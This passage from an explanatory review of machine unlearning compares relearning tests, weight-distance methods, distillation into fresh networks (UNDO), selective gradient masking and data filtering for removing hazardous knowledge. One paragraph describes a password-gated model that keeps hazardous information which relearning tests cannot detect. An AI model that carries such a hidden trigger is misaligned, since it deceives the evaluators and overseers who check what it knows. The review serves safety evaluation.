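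Adding blending and ascent to an existing method for removing nudity from an image generator made relearning faster. The delay fell from 538 to 517, although the share of prompts that produced nude images also fell, from 41% to 33%. The paper attributes the shorter delay to the optimiser used for relearning. Another possible reason is that a badly damaged model may be slow to learn anything, and the combined method seems to have damaged the generator less, since its ordinary pictures were more realistic.

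Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, studied relearning in image classifiers small enough to retrain. They removed 500 unusual aeroplane pictures from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. A model retrained without these pictures classified about half of them correctly, and so did models unlearned with SCRUB and several other methods. They then fine-tuned all the models on the retain set, which contained none of the 500 pictures. The retrained model stayed at about half, but the unlearned ones rose to nearly 100%. The pictures had to be unusual to reveal this difference, because a retrained model classifies typical ones correctly anyway.

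The methods that failed had barely moved the weights. Siddiqui and colleagues measured the distance between the old and new weights, ‖w − w₀‖, and found that a larger distance generally went with more resistance to relearning. They tried two ways to increase it. One adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight and then fine-tunes on the retain set. This resembles noisy fine-tuning with a certificate, but without the clipping and the calculated noise level that the proof requires. The other, weight-distance regularization, minimises

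R(w) − κ‖w − w₀‖

where κ sets how strongly the distance counts. Both resisted relearning far better than the earlier methods, and TAR added no resistance at all in these classifiers. The most resistant methods also had the lowest test accuracy. Siddiqui and colleagues gave every unlearning method 100 passes over the data, compared with 300 for the original training, though they report that their own methods already resisted better after a single pass.

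How far the weights moved isn't enough to show that the information is gone. For example, NoT flips the signs of a layer's weights, which changes each weight by twice its magnitude but doesn't remove any information by itself.

### Resistance without removal

Slow relearning can mean that the information is absent or that the model has become hard to train. A comment on *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM* describes an extreme case. If fine-tuning resistance ever worked well, a developer could make a model that reveals hazardous information only when the prompt contains a password. The weights would still hold the information, but a relearning test would not detect it. The comment argues that the test is usable because good resistance is hopeless against someone with full access to the weights and decent resources.

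That argument gets weaker as methods that train models to resist relearning get better. A tester who sees slow relearning should at least vary the step size and try training an adapter as well as the full weights. Teaching the model some invented facts of the same kind also helps. If the model is slow to learn those too, its slow relearning is weak evidence that the original information was removed. If it learns them at normal speed, that is more encouraging, but the test wouldn't detect a password that unlocks the original information.

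### Training a fresh network on the outputs

Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Developers already use it to make smaller models that are cheaper to run. If the student starts from random weights, it can learn only what the teacher's outputs reveal, so it should not learn anything that is stored in the teacher's weights but never appears in those outputs.

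In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first tested whether a model can retain knowledge that its behaviour doesn't show. They trained one small language model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs on both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. This is the best result that an unlearning method working on outputs could achieve. But when they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to match the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. They found the same pattern in arithmetic, with multiplication and division as the forgotten skills.

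In practice there is no retrained model to copy, so Lee and colleagues trained student models to copy unlearned models instead. The students always relearned more slowly than their teachers, and some came close to a model trained on perfectly filtered data. The filtered-data model also provides a baseline for the number of relearning steps, which usually lacks one.

The student's quality still depends on the teacher's. In the arithmetic test, RMU produced a teacher that solved 62% of the problems it was meant to retain and 6.8% of those it was meant to forget. A method that pushes the model towards equal probabilities for every token produced a teacher that solved 80% and 1.3%, and that teacher's student resisted relearning better. A teacher that makes the correct year conspicuously improbable would presumably pass that clue on to its student.

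The text used for distillation can include the forgotten subject, because the student is trained to match the teacher's predictions rather than the word that actually comes next. Lee and colleagues therefore needed labels for only about 0.01% of the pretraining data, for the initial unlearning, whereas filtering would have required labels for all of it.

A fresh student costs roughly as much as a new training run. To save computation, Lee and colleagues start the student from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

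w_student = (1 − α)w + αβN

N is a set of random starting weights. With α = 0 the copy is undamaged, and with α = 1 and β = 1 it is a fresh network. If α is 0.6 and β is 0.1, a weight of 0.5 combined with a random value of 0.2 becomes 0.212, so most of the damage comes from shrinking the weights. Raising α made the student more resistant but increased the training it needed. Changing β had much less effect.

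At its strongest setting, this method, UNDO, matched the resistance of retraining on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% of the computation. Lee and colleagues stopped distilling once the student regained 95% of the teacher's performance on retained material, so some of the saving comes from accepting a slightly weaker model.

The evidence is weaker for realistic knowledge. On WMDP, using a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion weights, UNDO slowed relearning for every combination tested. It also lowered MMLU performance by an average of 4.88%, and other methods had a similar trade-off between resistance to relearning and general ability. Lee and colleagues distilled on text equal to 0.015% of the original pretraining data and suspect that this was too little, which a large developer could test by using more.

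### Reserving weights for knowledge that may have to go

Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, prepares for a removal during the original training. It steers what the model learns from marked data into a small set of weights that the developer can delete later. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking (SGTM). They reserve a few hidden units and an attention head in each block of the network, and treat three kinds of text differently:

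| Text | Weights used to predict it | Weights it can change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marked as the subject to remove | All | Only the reserved ones |
| Marked as something else | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| Unmarked | All | All |

After training, the reserved weights are set to zero. The training described in the middle row prepares the rest of the network to work without them. The 2024 version blocked gradients at the activations, which also disturbed the gradients of other weights. SGTM blocks only the final update to each weight, and it damaged retained knowledge less than the 2024 version did.

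Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and used SGTM to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. Labels came from Wikipedia's topic classifier, so articles on other subjects still contained some biology. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which dropped biology articles before training, and a strict filter, which also dropped medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. At any loss on general subjects, SGTM had a higher loss on biology than either filter. It also kept some knowledge of the neighbouring subjects that the strict filter dropped.

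They then trained each model on a mixture of biology and other text until its biology loss matched that of an ordinary model:

| Method | Relearning steps | Biology tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RMU applied after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

Relearning took about seven times as long after SGTM as after RMU. Some of this resistance may come from the SGTM model being slightly weaker overall. When a weakly filtered model's training was stopped early, at the same general loss as the SGTM model, it relearned biology at a similar pace in the later stages. SGTM needed only about 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

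Its main advantage over filtering is that it tolerates wrong labels. In a second experiment, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on simple stories in English and Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unmarked. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the equivalent of less than 1% of the unmarked text had leaked into the rest of the network. A filter with the same labels would have let the model learn from all 144 million tokens.

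The likely reason is that marked Spanish text trains the reserved weights first, and the model then uses those weights for unmarked Spanish text, which mostly updates them too. Measurements of the gradients support this. Encouragingly, leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, but even the Wikipedia model is tiny by current standards. None of these experiments involved truly hazardous knowledge.

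A developer has to choose the subject before training starts, so SGTM can't help with an existing model. This isn't much of an obstacle if the subject is already known to be dangerous. One training run also yields two models, and the developer could keep the complete one for trusted biosecurity researchers.

### Filtering the data or retraining

Removing the unwanted text and training from scratch avoids the question of what a negation step left behind, but it still depends on finding that text. Shilov and colleagues cite a hazardous-biology filter from 2025 that caught 98% of its target text, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. Using it meant discarding over 8% of the training data. A looser filter would keep more useful text but miss more hazardous text.

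Because retraining is expensive, filtering mostly makes sense for the next model a developer already plans to train. Filtering also can't stop users from putting the missing information into a prompt. Models trained on filtered data have proved vulnerable to this, and Shilov and colleagues expect the same of SGTM.

### A person's records and a hazardous topic

Suppose a lab has to remove one person's records from an image classifier and knowledge of a dangerous class of pathogens from a language model. The records are easier to remove because the lab can list them. If the classifier takes a few hours to train, the lab should delete every copy of the records and retrain. It can then state that it trained the new classifier without them, a claim it could not make after any amount of gradient ascent on the old one.

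If retraining takes too long, the next method to try depends on how the lab built the classifier. If it is a linear layer on top of a network trained on public images, a Newton step with calculated noise is quick and supports a claim of removal with a stated ε and δ. For a deep network with no useful certificate, adding noise and fine-tuning on the retain set is a reasonable fallback. The lab should first test this on a smaller model that it can retrain, with unusual records in the forget set, and check whether further training on the retain set restores what the model learned from those records. If the procedure passes, the lab can claim that it resembled retraining in those tests, but not that this person's data is gone.

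The lab can also prepare for later deletion requests. Siddiqui and colleagues mention an older scheme that splits the training data into parts and trains a separate model on each, so that a deletion requires retraining only the affected model. This can reduce accuracy, and many simultaneous requests can still require retraining every model.

Nobody can list every text that contributes to knowledge of a pathogen, so the lab needs a different approach for the language model. If it intends to publish the weights, outsiders can train the model however they like, and present evidence suggests that a better-aimed negation step is too weak to withstand that. Unlearning followed by distillation into a fresh network is the best option for an existing model, and it adds little work if the lab was already going to distil a smaller version. For the next model, the lab can filter out clearly hazardous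 text and use SGTM for text that the filter might miss, although nobody has yet shown that this works in a large model.

If the weights stay on the lab's servers and customers can't fine-tune them, CIR with MCU may be a sensible interim measure, because it takes only a short training run. Customers could still try jailbreaks, which Xiao and colleagues didn't test.

Whichever method the lab chooses, it should run the relearning test on held-out facts about the pathogens and, if it has the budget, compare the result with that of a small model trained on filtered text. A good result supports the claim that a stated amount of training, of the kinds tested, recovered no more than the comparison model learned. The model may still be able to help someone with the topic, because general biology remains in its weights and a user can supply the rest.
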